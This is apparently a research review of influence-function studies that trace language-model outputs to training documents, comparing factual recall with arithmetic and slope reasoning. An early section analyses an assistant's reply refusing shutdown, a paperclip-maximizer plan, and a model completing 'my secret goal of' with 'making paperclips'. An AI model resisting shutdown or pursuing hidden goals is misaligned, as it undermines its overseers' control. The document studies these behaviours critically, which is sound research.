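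The results for mathematics partly counter this objection. Arithmetic is also a general skill that many documents could teach, yet worked mathematics reached the top for the clips problem on the same model. If the model had planned its paperclip factory, one might expect business plans or strategy guides to surface in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because worked arithmetic looks distinctive, whereas almost every story and instruction manual involves steps toward a goal. The absence of planning documents is therefore only weak evidence that the model did not plan.

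The presence of AI-risk essays is also limited evidence of what the model learned from them. The essay about the coffee-fetching robot describes a behavior and explains the reasoning behind it, which is that a machine needs to survive to finish its task. A model could learn from this text to copy the behavior, repeat the argument or apply the argument to new goals. Any of these would give the essay a high influence score.

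A high score may also reflect the topic of a reply more than the disposition it shows. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kowal and colleagues that standard influence scores tend to pick out documents related to generic concepts in a query instead of the specific trait under study. To address this in their own experiments on grammar and facts, Sindlinger and colleagues took a document's influence on a correct sentence and subtracted its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, so that whatever the two sentences share cancels out.

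A similar test for the shutdown query would compare the refusal with a reply that consents. If the HAL passage raised the log-probability of the refusal by 0.08 and of the consenting reply by 0.07, most of its influence on the refusal would come from the subject of machines and shutdown, and only 0.01 would favor refusing. The 2023 paper does not report such a comparison.

A remark in Grosse's talk gives better evidence for imitation. When the team asked the same question about staplers, the assistant did not produce this kind of plan. A planner that reasons from a goal to the resources it needs should treat staplers and paperclips alike, whereas a model that has read many essays about paperclip maximizers would respond to the word "paperclips". The thin spread of influence cannot explain this difference in behavior, which doesn't depend on which documents rank highest. However, this is only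 one informal observation, and it applies to the paperclip plan, not to the refusal to be shut down.

### From an available reply to a chosen one

Because the scan covered only pretraining data, it can explain why the model was able to refuse but not why the finished assistant chose to. A developer would also have to trace the fine-tuning data to explain that choice.

Grosse and colleagues expected this to be harder. A fine-tuning set is small compared with the number of parameters, so many parameter settings fit it equally well. The setting that training reaches depends on the optimizer and on what the model learned in pretraining, and current influence functions do not model this dependence.

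In Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, the stories and essays in the 2023 lists are part of what the assistant's character is made from. Anthropic's *persona selection model* post names HAL 9000 as an example of the "concerning baggage" that comes with being an AI. Experiments in 2026 tested whether adding different stories about AI to the training data changes how models behave.

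Marks and colleagues also give a paperclip example from a finished assistant, Claude Opus 4. They asked what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, ending with "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". They consider it extremely implausible that training after pretraining had rewarded this goal, and infer that the model drew on familiar AI characters from its pretraining data. They did not trace the reply to any documents. The example suggests where the model may have found the content of the goal, but it does not show that the model had a secret goal, because the opening they wrote already implied one.

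Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is. The underlying model might only simulate the assistant, or it might have goals of its own and play the assistant to pursue them.

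## Facts and reasoning compared, 2024: which documents matter

The 2023 scan had too few queries of each kind to compare facts with reasoning. Ruis and colleagues designed their study for that comparison and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025. They wanted to find out whether a model that seems to work out 7 − 4 and then 3 × 7 is calculating or retrieving two answers it has seen many times. In a blog post about the study, written with Mozes and other colleagues, Laura Ruis says she began the project expecting to find retrieval.

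The team studied two of Cohere's Command R models, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. The team drew six examples from each training batch, giving a sample of 5 million documents that resembles the full data in content and in when it was used in training.

Each model answered 40 factual, 40 reasoning and 20 control queries. The reasoning queries cover three tasks, with 20 queries each. Only the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and only the larger one solved linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. Both models found the slope of the line through two points, using the same 20 pairs. The team chose tasks on which a model got at least 80% of 100 trial questions right. To reach that level, they had to keep the problems easy, so no answer is a fraction, for example, and x is always positive. The prompts asked for step-by-step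 answers, and the influence scores cover every step.

For each model, the team picked 40 factual questions, 20 that the model answered correctly and 20 that it got wrong. The two sets have 16 questions in common.

The control queries look like the others but can be answered without recall or calculation, because the prompt contains the answer. One states that the tallest mountain on the planet Zog is Wirtu, at 29,029 feet, and then asks for the mountain's name and height. Another states that a line has a slope of −22 and asks for the slope.

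The completions came from fine-tuned versions of the models, which follow instructions better, but the scan left out the fine-tuning data. Ruis and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly enhances abilities a model already has. But it may also have taught the models how to lay out a step-by-step answer, and layout affects some of the results.

### The search for answers

If a model retrieves an answer, documents that contain the answer should rank high. Ruis and colleagues looked for answers in the top 500 documents for each query, the top 0.01% of the sample. To reduce noise, they first divided each score by the size of the document's gradient and ranked the documents again. They searched the top 100 for keywords and checked the matches by hand. They then used Command R+, a larger Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, to search all 500, and checked its results.

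A factual answer counted only if it appeared in full in one document. A reasoning answer also counted if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Factual answers found, counting repeats | 30 | 15 |
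| Reasoning answers found, counting repeats | 2 | 0 |

The percentages cover only queries the model got right, according to the blog post by Ruis and colleagues. So 55% means 11 of 20 facts, and 7.4% means two of 27 calculations. Among the facts a model got wrong, the answer turned up only once for each model. This is unsurprising, because the scores measure influence on what the model wrote, and there is no particular reason to expect a page with the right answer to make a wrong one more likely.

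The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, and the sample probably contains fewer pages that answer them. The drop from 55% to 30% therefore doesn't show that larger models depend less on pages that state the answer.

For the Everest question, the documents at ranks 1, 4, 6 and 7 contain the answer. The top document is a trivia list that includes almost the same question. For a question about who painted 32 canvases of Campbell's soup cans, five of the top 500 documents name the artist. Some of the documents with answers are in other languages, such as a Portuguese news story about a young climber on Everest.

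Even when a document contained a reasoning answer, that may not be why it ranked high. For (5 − 3) × 12, the second-ranked document includes 5 − 3 = 2 in a set of worked exercises on the order of operations. The same document is in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic queries, so it probably ranks high because it shows the method. By contrast, a page that gives "maggot" as the name for a housefly larva ranks sixth for the query on that fact and is not in the top ten for any other query.

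Ruis and colleagues searched part of the documents outside the top 500, again with keywords and Command R+, to check whether the answers to the calculations were missing from the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, they found documents that contain the answer to a step. For example, (5 + 4) × 2 requires 5 + 4 = 9, and this sum appears in a post, ranked 2,140th, about a number puzzle. For one query they found both steps, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. The second document ranks so low that its estimated effect is to make the completion less likely.

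For the smaller model, the two searches together found 43 documents with the answer to a reasoning step, and nine of them (21%) ranked in the top 0.02%. Of 73 documents with a factual answer, 35 (48%) ranked that high. The difference is still clear, but smaller than the gap between 55% and 7.4%.

For the larger model, the check gives little support to the claim that answers were present but ranked low. The team found only seven documents with the answer to a reasoning step, and four ranked in the top 0.02%. The slope and equation queries use numbers up to 100, compared with 20 for the arithmetic queries, so a step such as 19 − 62 = −43 is probably rare in ordinary text. The larger model's top 500 documents may lack the answers mostly because the sample doesn't contain them.

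Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the training data could include rare documents that contain the answers and strongly influence the model's output. But they think a model is unlikely to depend on such rare text to subtract and multiply small numbers.

### Documents that help with many problems

If the models learned a method instead of individual answers, the documents they learned it from should help with every problem of the same kind. Ruis and colleagues tested this by calculating how the influence of all 5 million documents correlated between queries.

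On the smaller model, pairs of slope queries had an average correlation of 0.32. Slope queries had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the control that gives the slope as −22. Pairs of factual queries averaged 0.06 on the smaller model and 0.03 on the larger one. Queries from different reasoning tasks mostly did not correlate either, so there is no sign that documents that help with linear equations also help with slopes.

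Squaring the correlation between two queries' scores gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for. That share is about 10% for a correlation of 0.32 and less than half a percent for a correlation of 0.06. The size of a correlation matters more here than its statistical significance, since with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.001 would be significant.

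Some pairs were far above the average. These two slope queries on the larger model have a correlation of 0.89, which corresponds to 79% of the variation:

| Step | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Points | (94, 62) and (95, 19) | (90, 20) and (94, 64) |
| Change in y | 19 − 62 = −43 | 64 − 20 = 44 |
| Change in x | 95 − 94 = 1 | 94 − 90 = 4 |
| Slope | −43 | 11 |

The two completions differ only in their numbers, so we can't tell from this pair whether the correlation comes from the shared method or the shared wording.

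Other pairs suggest that formatting affects the correlation. In one pair on the smaller model, both lines have a slope of −22 and the completions use the same formula in almost the same words, but one completion has fewer line breaks. Their correlation is 0.55. Two arithmetic queries with nearly identical wording, (5 − 3) × 12 and (4 − 2) × 15, have a correlation of 0.94, but the correlation is 0.49 for (5 + 6) × 10 and (6 + 10) × 6, where the model phrased one sentence differently.

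Formatting can produce a correlation between queries that require no reasoning. One control query states how many children are on a bus, another states how many marbles are in a jar, and each then asks for that number. Their correlation is 0.38. Two factual queries, on the symbol for gold and the larva of a housefly, have a correlation of 0.63 on the smaller model. Ruis and colleagues attribute this to the form of the answers, both short sentences with the key word in quotation marks.

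To allow for such effects, they found the highest correlation between each group of queries and any query of a different kind. They then counted how many pairs within the group exceeded it:

| Group of queries | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35 billion | 138 of 190 (73%) |
| Slopes | 7 billion | 120 of 190 (63%) |
| Arithmetic | 7 billion | 84 of 190 (44%) |
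| Linear equations | 35 billion | 34 of 190 (18%) |
| Facts | 7 billion | 5 of 780 (0.6%) |
| Facts | 35 billion | 0 of 780 |

Slope queries pass this test well, but linear-equation queries barely pass. Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation between linear-equation queries, and they connect this to the model's less reliable performance on that task.

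The comparison with facts is also somewhat uneven. The 20 slope queries are the same question with different numbers, whereas the 40 factual queries are about unrelated subjects. A fairer comparison would use 20 factual queries with the same wording, such as questions about the capitals of 20 countries. Their scores might correlate too, if only because the answers would look alike.

The numbers in a completion seem to have little effect on the correlations, although they are the only part the model has to calculate. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the attention layers may determine the numbers, and their scan left out most of the parameters in those layers. If so, the shared documents may explain why the model divides the change in y by the change in x, but not how it gets 44 from 64 − 20.

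### Formulas and code

Many of the influential documents for the slope queries are procedural, meaning they show how to do the task without containing the particular answer. Documents that calculate a slope with a formula or code appear in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 queries on the smaller model and for all 20 on the larger one. One contains a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1) for any two points. Another is a multiple-choice question about the slope of a line, with the same formula as the correct option.

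Ruis and colleagues identified 20 documents with slope procedures by hand, seven with code and 13 with equations. These appear 38 times in the smaller model's top-100 lists and 51 times in the larger model's, or about twice per list. This is far more than chance would produce, since a random list of 100 would contain one of the 20 only about once in 2,500 tries. The team did not identify the other 98 or so documents in each list as slope procedures.

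The team also asked Command R+ to choose labels describing how each of the top 500 documents relates to its query. For slope queries on the smaller model, it labeled about three quarters of the documents as similar arithmetic on similar numbers. For linear equations, the most common label was for mathematics that contains linear equations but doesn't solve them. The labels are rough, and the team discarded the one for step-by-step reasoning because Command R+ applied it to almost every document.

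The sources of the documents also differ between facts and reasoning. For reasoning queries, the share of the top 50 documents that come from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites known especially for programming, is 50 times its share of the training data on the smaller model and 62 times on the larger one. Among the top 5,000 to 50,000 documents, other code has about twice its normal share for reasoning queries but half for factual queries. For facts, the over-represented sources are Wikipedia, at five to six times its normal share of the top 50, and a collection of mathematics and trivia, at 16 to 27 times.

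The rankings are weak evidence that code teaches models to reason. Code is similarly over-represented at the bottom of the rankings, among documents that make the completions less likely, and the control queries show much the same pattern although they need no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues point out that the clearest differences from the controls are that Wikipedia matters more for real facts and scientific preprints matter more for real reasoning. Training experiments are better evidence that code helps, and Ruis and colleagues cite work by Aryabumi and colleagues (2024), which found that code in the training data is important for reasoning performance.

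Ruis and colleagues did not retrain the models without the slope documents, so the effect of those documents remains an estimate. They did run a smaller test on a related 7-billion-parameter model, which they fine-tuned on 8,000 reading questions that often require counting or arithmetic. Removing the 2,000 highest-scoring examples lowered accuracy to 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random. The high-scoring examples therefore mattered more than random ones, at least in fine-tuning, but the test doesn't show why.

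Sindlinger and colleagues make this criticism of earlier studies, including one by Ruis and colleagues. A page with the slope formula, for instance, might score high because it contains the words "slope of the line" and a list of numbered steps. Sindlinger and colleagues instead compare influence on the correct sentence with influence on an incorrect one. This comparison was essential for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", because influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to identify the relevant training sentences.

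Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) later tested directly whether a model can learn a procedure from text that only describes it. In *Programming by Backprop*, which has Ruis as its last author, they fine-tuned models on short Python functions made of invented sequences of arithmetic operations. For some functions, the training data also included worked examples with particular inputs. For others, the models saw only the code and later had to work out what it returned.

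To learn to execute code, the models needed worked examples of other functions, showing how code relates to results, as well as training to predict the code itself. They learned better when training separated the two into stages. Under those conditions, one piece of code could replace up to 100 worked examples. Code also taught the procedures more effectively than instructions in ordinary language. Still, the models were less reliable than when the prompt included the function.

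The work by Cook and colleagues makes it plausible that a page with the slope formula helps a model calculate slopes, provided the model has also seen many worked calculations. But they fine-tuned models on carefully arranged data, so their results don't show how often models learn this way in pretraining, where nobody arranges the formulas and examples.

### Disagreement between the two models

The two models shared 36 prompts, 16 factual and 20 on slopes. For the same prompt, the influence scores of the 5 million documents on one model hardly correlate with their scores on the other. The average correlation is 0.02, or 0.03 for slopes alone. The highest is only 0.19, for the capital of Belgium, even though both models gave exactly the same answer.

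Ruis and colleagues infer that the larger model relies on very different data from the smaller one. They relate this to the 2023 finding that influential documents for larger models are more abstractly related to the query. Errors in the scores could also produce low correlations between the two models, since the team had to approximate the curvature separately for each. The high correlations within a single model do not rule this out, because two nearly identical completions have nearly identical gradients, and any errors in their scores will be nearly identical too.

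One way to separate these explanations, not included in the 2024 study, would be to train the same model twice, with the documents in a different order, and compare the scores. If those scores also correlated at only 0.02, the size of the model would not be the cause.

Experiments with whole datasets show much more agreement between models of different sizes. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and measured how well they predicted six kinds of test text. Datasets that worked well for a model with 57 million parameters generally also worked well for one with 760 million, which took 175 times as much compute to train. The agreement was weaker for two question-and-answer sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

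The two results are compatible because differences between individual documents can average out over a whole dataset. Wikipedia could help two models equally with trivia even if different pages influenced each. The slope documents show something similar on a small scale. Of the 20 that Ruis and colleagues identified, 18 appear in the smaller model's top-100 lists and eight in the larger model's, but only six appear in both. The finding that formulas and code influence slope calculations therefore holds for both models, but a document's high score on one model is a poor guide to its score on the other.

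## Facts and reasoning compared, 2024: how concentrated the influence is

Ruis and colleagues also measured how strongly documents influenced each answer. Per nat, documents usually influence factual answers more than reasoning answers, which fits the common summary "facts concentrated, reasoning diffuse". But on the larger model, the highest-ranked documents hold a bigger share of the positive influence for reasoning than for facts. They describe the influence as "less spread out for reasoning than for factual questions".

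Both results come from the same curves. If we plot a document's influence per nat against its rank, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the top of the ranking is close to a straight line:

$$
\log(\text{influence at rank } r) \;=\; \log C \;-\; s \log r
$$

C is the fitted line's value for the top document's influence and sets the line's height, while s sets its steepness. The lines for facts are mostly higher than those for reasoning, and on the larger model the lines for reasoning are steeper.

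### The size of the influence

For each query, the team ranked the documents with positive scores and added up their influence per nat, starting with the highest. On both models, the running total for most factual queries was larger than for reasoning queries at every point in the ranking. The gap was wider on the larger model. Documents with negative scores showed a similar pattern.

Influence also varied more between factual queries than between reasoning queries. At the same rank, documents were much more influential for some facts than for others, and for a few factual queries they were less influential than for the reasoning queries. The team took this as a sign that facts depend on rare documents.

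The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which might partly explain why its scores varied most. It can't be the whole reason for the difference between models, because when the team compared them on only the 36 prompts they shared, the larger model's scores were still larger and more variable. Obscurity could also contribute to the difference between facts and reasoning, because the factual questions mix famous and obscure subjects, while each model's reasoning questions come from only two templates. Questions that differ only in their numbers would probably have similar amounts of influence however the model answers them.

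In their blog post, Ruis and colleagues also compared the sizes of the strongest scores on the shared prompts:

| Larger model's scores relative to the smaller model's | Facts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 most positive: average ratio | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 50,000 most positive: fraction larger on the larger model | 81% | 54% |
| 50,000 most negative: average ratio | 0.85 | 1.53 |
| 50,000 most negative: fraction larger on the larger model | 20% | 81% |

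They suggest that the larger model learns more from the same documents, mainly about facts. The negative scores don't fit this explanation well. If the larger model simply responded more strongly to text about facts, its negative scores for facts should have grown too, but they shrank. For reasoning, the negative scores grew more than the positive ones.

### The steepness of the ranking

The team measured steepness by fitting a straight line to the top 500 documents for each query and averaging the slopes. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of query did not really differ.

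| Answers | Model | Reasoning slope | Factual slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 billion | −0.36 ± 0.03 | −0.34 ± 0.03 | below 0.1 |
| Correct | 35 billion | −0.36 ± 0.04 | −0.32 ± 0.05 | below 0.05 |
| Incorrect | 7 billion | −0.33 ± 0.02 | −0.34 ± 0.04 | above 0.1 |
| Incorrect | 35 billion | −0.38 ± 0.04 | −0.34 ± 0.04 | below 0.1 |

The ± figures must be standard deviations across queries, because differences this small would not be significant if the figures were standard errors. Reasoning is steeper in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

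A slope of −0.36 means that the top document has about 9.4 times the influence of the 500th, since 500^0.36 ≈ 9.4. With a slope of −0.32, it has about 7.3 times the influence. This difference has little effect on how many of the highest-ranked documents it takes to reach half of the top 500's combined influence, which is 172 with the steeper slope and 183 with the flatter one. If all 500 had equal influence, it would take 250.

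The slopes for individual reasoning and factual queries also overlap a lot. If the slopes follow a bell curve, a random reasoning query that the larger model answers correctly would have a steeper slope than a random factual one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The steeper slope also narrows the relative gap in influence toward the top of the ranking. Suppose the 500th document for a fact has twice the influence per nat of the 500th document for a calculation. With the larger model's average slopes for correct answers, the top document for the fact would have only about 1.6 times the influence of the top document for the calculation.

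Over the whole ranking, top share rose faster for reasoning queries than for factual ones on the larger model, but looked about the same for both on the smaller model. When the team counted only correct answers, top share rose slightly faster for reasoning on the smaller model too, though the error bars overlapped. The team shared the doubts of Grosse and colleagues about top share, which ignores negative scores.

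### Comparing the slopes with the 2023 exponents

The 2023 study described its tails with exponents instead of slopes, so comparing them requires converting one to the other. A document's rank is the number of documents that score at least as high as it does. If influence falls with rank as r^(−s), the number of documents that score at least x falls as x^(−1/s). The probability density, which describes how common scores near x are, then falls as x^(−(1 + 1/s)). *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (2010) gives a short proof of this relation.

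For correct answers on the larger model, the density exponent is therefore about 3.8 for reasoning (1 + 1/0.36) and 4.1 for facts (1 + 1/0.32). Reasoning has the heavier tail because its exponent is lower.

The 2023 exponents, α, can be read in two ways. They may already be density exponents, as the paper's statement about infinite standard deviations implies, or the density exponent may be α + 1, as its printed formula implies. For the three queries with the lowest exponents, the two readings imply very different rankings:

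| 2023 query | α | Top document relative to the 500th, if α is the density exponent | The same ratio under the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paperclip query | 2.1 | 284 | 19 |
| Shutdown | 2.28 | 128 | 15 |
| Water | 2.57 | 52 | 11 |

The density reading is more likely. Grosse and colleagues require α to be greater than 1, as a density exponent must be, whereas the printed formula would work for any positive α. They also took the threshold for their goodness-of-fit test from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), which uses α for the density exponent.

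On either reading, these three tails are heavier than the 2024 averages. At least part of the difference may come from the studies rather than the kinds of query, because the water query is factual and its tail is also heavier than the 2024 average for facts. The difference may not mean that influence is more concentrated for replies about shutdown or paperclips than for facts and reasoning.

The comparison also uses only the three heaviest of the eight tails from 2023, but averages from 2024. The other five 2023 queries typically have infinite third or fourth moments (averages of the scores' third or fourth powers). If the exponents describe the probability density, this puts those of the five queries between 3 and 5, the same range as the 2024 averages.

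The two studies also used different models, training data and fitting methods. The 2023 team used maximum likelihood, which finds the exponent that makes the observed scores most probable, while the 2024 team fitted a straight line to the ranks. When Clauset and colleagues tested both methods on 10,000 artificial continuous values with a true exponent of 2.5, maximum likelihood gave 2.50 and the line through the ranks gave 2.49. The choice of method matters little, then, when the data follow a power law. But the 2023 test rejected a power law for water, and the two methods can give different exponents for the same scores if the true curve bends.

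Both studies fitted the top 500 of about 5 million documents. Only the 2024 team divided its scores by nats, which does not affect the comparison because dividing all of a query's scores by the same number leaves the slope unchanged.

### Noise or repetition

Ruis and colleagues had expected factual queries to have the steeper rankings, so they looked for reasons the result might be wrong. The larger model's steepest ranking, with a slope of −0.45, was for a question about the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). Its top document lists the times of a lunar eclipse in December 1946, as seen from an island in Kiribati. This was the only query whose top document had no apparent connection to the question. But irrelevant documents appeared more often in the larger model's rankings, and the team noticed none in the smaller model's.

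The eclipse page alone cannot have made the slope this steep. In a line fitted to 500 documents, doubling the top document's score steepens the slope by less than 0.01. The top score would have to be more than 3,000 times as high to move the slope from −0.36 to −0.45 by itself. If noise made this ranking steep, many irrelevant documents must have contributed.

The team doubts that noise explains the difference between facts and slope calculations, because noise should affect all queries equally. But the same amount of noise could have unequal effects. If irrelevant documents with large gradients add similar amounts of influence per nat to every query, they would stand out more for reasoning queries, whose relevant documents usually have less influence. The smaller model gives some evidence against this explanation, because its reasoning rankings were also slightly steeper for correct answers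 even though they contained no obviously irrelevant documents.

A direct check would be to fit the slopes again after rescaling all gradients to the same length, as Sindlinger and colleagues did. If the difference disappeared, noise would be the likely cause. Ruis and colleagues made a similar correction before reading the top documents, but they don't report slopes for the corrected scores.

If the difference is real, it may be because a model needs to see a fact many times before it memorizes it. Many pages would then contribute to a factual answer, and influence would fall slowly with rank. Ruis and colleagues add that web pages and news, which make up most of the training data, are more likely to contain relevant facts than relevant calculations. Useful pages may therefore appear far down the ranking for a factual query. On this account, factual queries have a larger number of influential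 documents than reasoning queries do, and each of those documents also has more influence.

The team supports this explanation by noting that the answer to a factual question often appears several times in the top 500 documents. But the smaller model's rankings contained only 30 answers for 11 questions, or about three per question, which is too few to determine the slope of a line through 500 documents. The explanation therefore works only if many other pages help with the fact without stating it in full, such as pages that mention only Everest or only its height.

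If repetition makes a ranking flatter, rankings should be flatter for factual questions the model answers correctly than for those it gets wrong. On the larger model, the average slopes are −0.32 for correct answers and −0.34 for incorrect ones, a difference in the expected direction but well within the spread between queries. On the smaller model, both averages are −0.34. These results give the repetition explanation little support.

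### Documents missing from the sample

The sample may also be misleading about reasoning. Perhaps the models depend on a few decisive documents for each calculation, and these are so rare that a sample of 5 million contained none of them. The sampled documents would then be unimportant ones, which would explain their low scores. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning would then depend on sparse and infrequent documents, the opposite of their conclusion. They consider this unlikely for three reasons.

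One argument is that the top documents for reasoning are clearly relevant, while answers to many of the steps are in the sample but have little influence. This argument is good for the smaller model's arithmetic but weaker for the larger model, because the team found few such answers in the sample for that model.

The team also points to correlations between queries of the same type, which show that many documents have similar effects on different calculations. But the correlations don't rule out rare documents with much stronger effects. A model could learn the general method from thousands of pages and still depend heavily on a few others for particular numbers.

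The last reason is that the results do not hold for the control queries, which suggests that the pattern for reasoning does not come merely from the wording of the questions. The team scored the control queries on the same 5 million documents, so we can't use them to draw conclusions about documents outside the sample.

The scores are low for all the reasoning queries, which is further evidence against missing documents. This makes moderately rare decisive documents unlikely, but it can't rule out very rare ones. If the sample contained one in every 1,000 training documents, and each of the 60 reasoning questions had 100 decisive documents of its own, the sample would contain about six of these 6,000 documents. The chance of missing them all would be about 0.25%, and any that it did contain should have noticeably high scores. With only ten decisive documents per question, the chance of missing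 them all would be about 55%.

If the reasoning rankings are missing a few decisive documents, adding them would raise the influence per nat at the top, which could reverse the result on size. It would also make those rankings steeper, which would strengthen the result on top share.

### Control queries and the length of the answer

The control queries make it harder to attribute the difference in the size of influence to recall versus reasoning. A model needs neither stored facts nor calculation to answer that a bus carries 21 children when the prompt has just stated the number. Even so, influence per nat was higher on average and varied much more for the control queries than for the reasoning queries, as it did for the factual queries. High and variable influence is therefore not unique to fact retrieval, and it may be more accurate to describe influence on the reasoning queries as unusually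 low and even.

The study leaves open whether answer length contributes to this. Many factual and control answers are a single sentence, such as "There are 21 kids in the bus," while the reasoning answers usually go through several steps. Dividing influence by nats makes long and short completions comparable only if each document influences all parts of a completion about equally.

A long answer could have lower scores even if it involved no reasoning. Suppose ten unrelated facts are joined into one completion. Each fact carries 3 nats and has one document that raises its log-probability by 0.03, so each document's influence on its own fact is 0.01 per nat. The joined completion carries 30 nats, and each document still adds only 0.03, or 0.001 per nat. The top document's influence per nat is a tenth of what it was, although the model recalls the same facts.

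The sum over all positive scores could fall too. Most documents have small effects that are positive for some of the ten facts and negative for others, so they partly cancel in the joined completion. If the effects are independent, the background influence per nat would fall to about a third (1/√10). Averaging over ten facts would also make the joined completions more alike, so there would be less variation between queries. Low scores and low variation are the two features that distinguish the reasoning queries.

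The real effect is probably smaller, because the steps of a calculation are related and a page about slopes may help with several of them. Length also doesn't clearly explain the steeper rankings. In the example, joining the facts would lower the whole line but leave it about as steep.

The predictability of query tokens could also affect influence scores. A token with probability p has a gradient roughly proportional to 1 − p and a loss of −ln p nats. The ratio is about 0.95 for a token with a probability of 90%, but only 0.39 for one with a probability of 10%, so predictable tokens are easier to influence per nat. This might raise the scores of control answers, which mostly repeat the prompt, but also those of reasoning answers, which repeat the prompt and use standard phrases.

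The existing scores could show whether longer answers have less influence per nat within each kind of query. A new scan could compare one-sentence facts with long factual answers, or score only the key words of each completion, such as "maggot" or the result of a subtraction. If the influence for long factual answers were as low and as evenly spread as that of the calculations, the difference in size would not be evidence that models use different methods to recall and to reason.

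## Later tests of facts and of trained reasoning, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 search for answers in highly ranked documents makes sense only if a model learns to state a fact mainly from documents that state it. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) had already built a test of whether attribution methods can find such documents, in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They call the problem of finding the training examples that taught a model a fact it asserts "fact tracing".

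To know the right sources in advance, they fine-tuned a pretrained model, mT5, on Wikipedia sentences with one name blanked out. They kept the facts the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. They then compared TracIn with BM25, a standard search formula. TracIn matches the gradients of a query and a training example without inverting a curvature matrix. BM25 counts the words two texts share, gives rare words more weight, and does not use the model.

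BM25 scored highest, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78. This measure is 1 if a true source always comes first and 0.5 if one always comes second. The best version of TracIn reached 0.62, even though it only had to rank a few hundred candidates that included all the true sources. Akyürek and colleagues suspected that mT5's pretraining data had contained similar sentences. If so, mT5 would have learned little from the fine-tuning sentences, and the influence on each fact might have been spread over many examples, each with a weak signal.

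When they repeated the test with invented facts about entities with names such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", both problems disappeared. TracIn ranked a true source first for every query, while BM25 scored lower, at 0.88, because the same entity could appear under different names. Gradients can therefore identify the source of a fact when the model has no other source for it.

Later benchmarks confirm that BM25 depends on wording. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25's accuracy drops sharply when queries are rephrased, and in *DATE-LM* (2025) attribution methods beat it once consistent changes to the answers broke the word overlap. But gradient methods also rely on shortcuts. According to *FASTTRACK*, TracIn tends to pick sentences with the same missing word, whatever fact they state.

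### A scan of 160 billion tokens

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied fact tracing to pretraining in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of English web text with 365 million passages and about 160 billion tokens. For the largest model, they scored every passage, rather than a sample, against 5,415 facts.

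Their method, TrackStar, processes each passage in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the passage's loss for nearly all parameters, including the attention layers that the scans of 2023 and 2024 mostly left out.
2. Divide each parameter's entry by its typical size, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are.
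4. Correct for curvature, and also weaken the directions that all the fact queries share, such as those that reflect the template of the prompt.
5. Rescale the result to length 1.

The query goes through the same steps, and its score with a passage is the cosine of the angle between the two results:

$$
\text{score}(d,q)=\frac{g(d)\cdot g(q)}{\lVert g(d)\rVert\,\lVert g(q)\rVert},\qquad g(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}
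$$

L is the loss, V holds the typical squared size of each gradient entry, and P is the random projection. R is the curvature matrix, which mixes an estimate from training passages with one from the queries. The team could store the compressed gradients, which took up 87 terabytes, and reuse them for any later query.

Without the rescaling in step 5 and the curvature correction, only 1.5% of facts had a passage stating them among their top ten, because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked higher. But rescaling also discards the size of the influence. A TrackStar score runs from −1 to 1 and is not a change in log-probability, so it gives neither influence per nat nor top share as measured in the earlier scans.

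Chang and colleagues used a "tail-patch" test to check whether highly ranked passages affect the model. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each fact.

The comparison used C4 and a set of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. On average, 2.5 of the Wikipedia sentences state each fact. Gecko, the third method in the table, is a neural text-search model.

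| | Wikipedia: stated in top ten | Wikipedia: rise in probability | C4: stated in top ten | C4: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 points | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 79.4% | 0.31 points | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 points | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52 points | – | – |

BM25, a text search method, is much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but on C4 TrackStar's passages raise the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact have less effect than the sentences TrackStar selects.

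### What the tail-patch test measures

The test measures how training on a passage once more would affect the finished model, not how much that passage originally helped the model learn the fact. It also favors gradient methods. TrackStar selects passages whose gradients at the end of training match the query's, and the test takes a gradient step from the same point. A page that taught the model the fact early in training may score poorly on both because the model has nothing left to learn from it.

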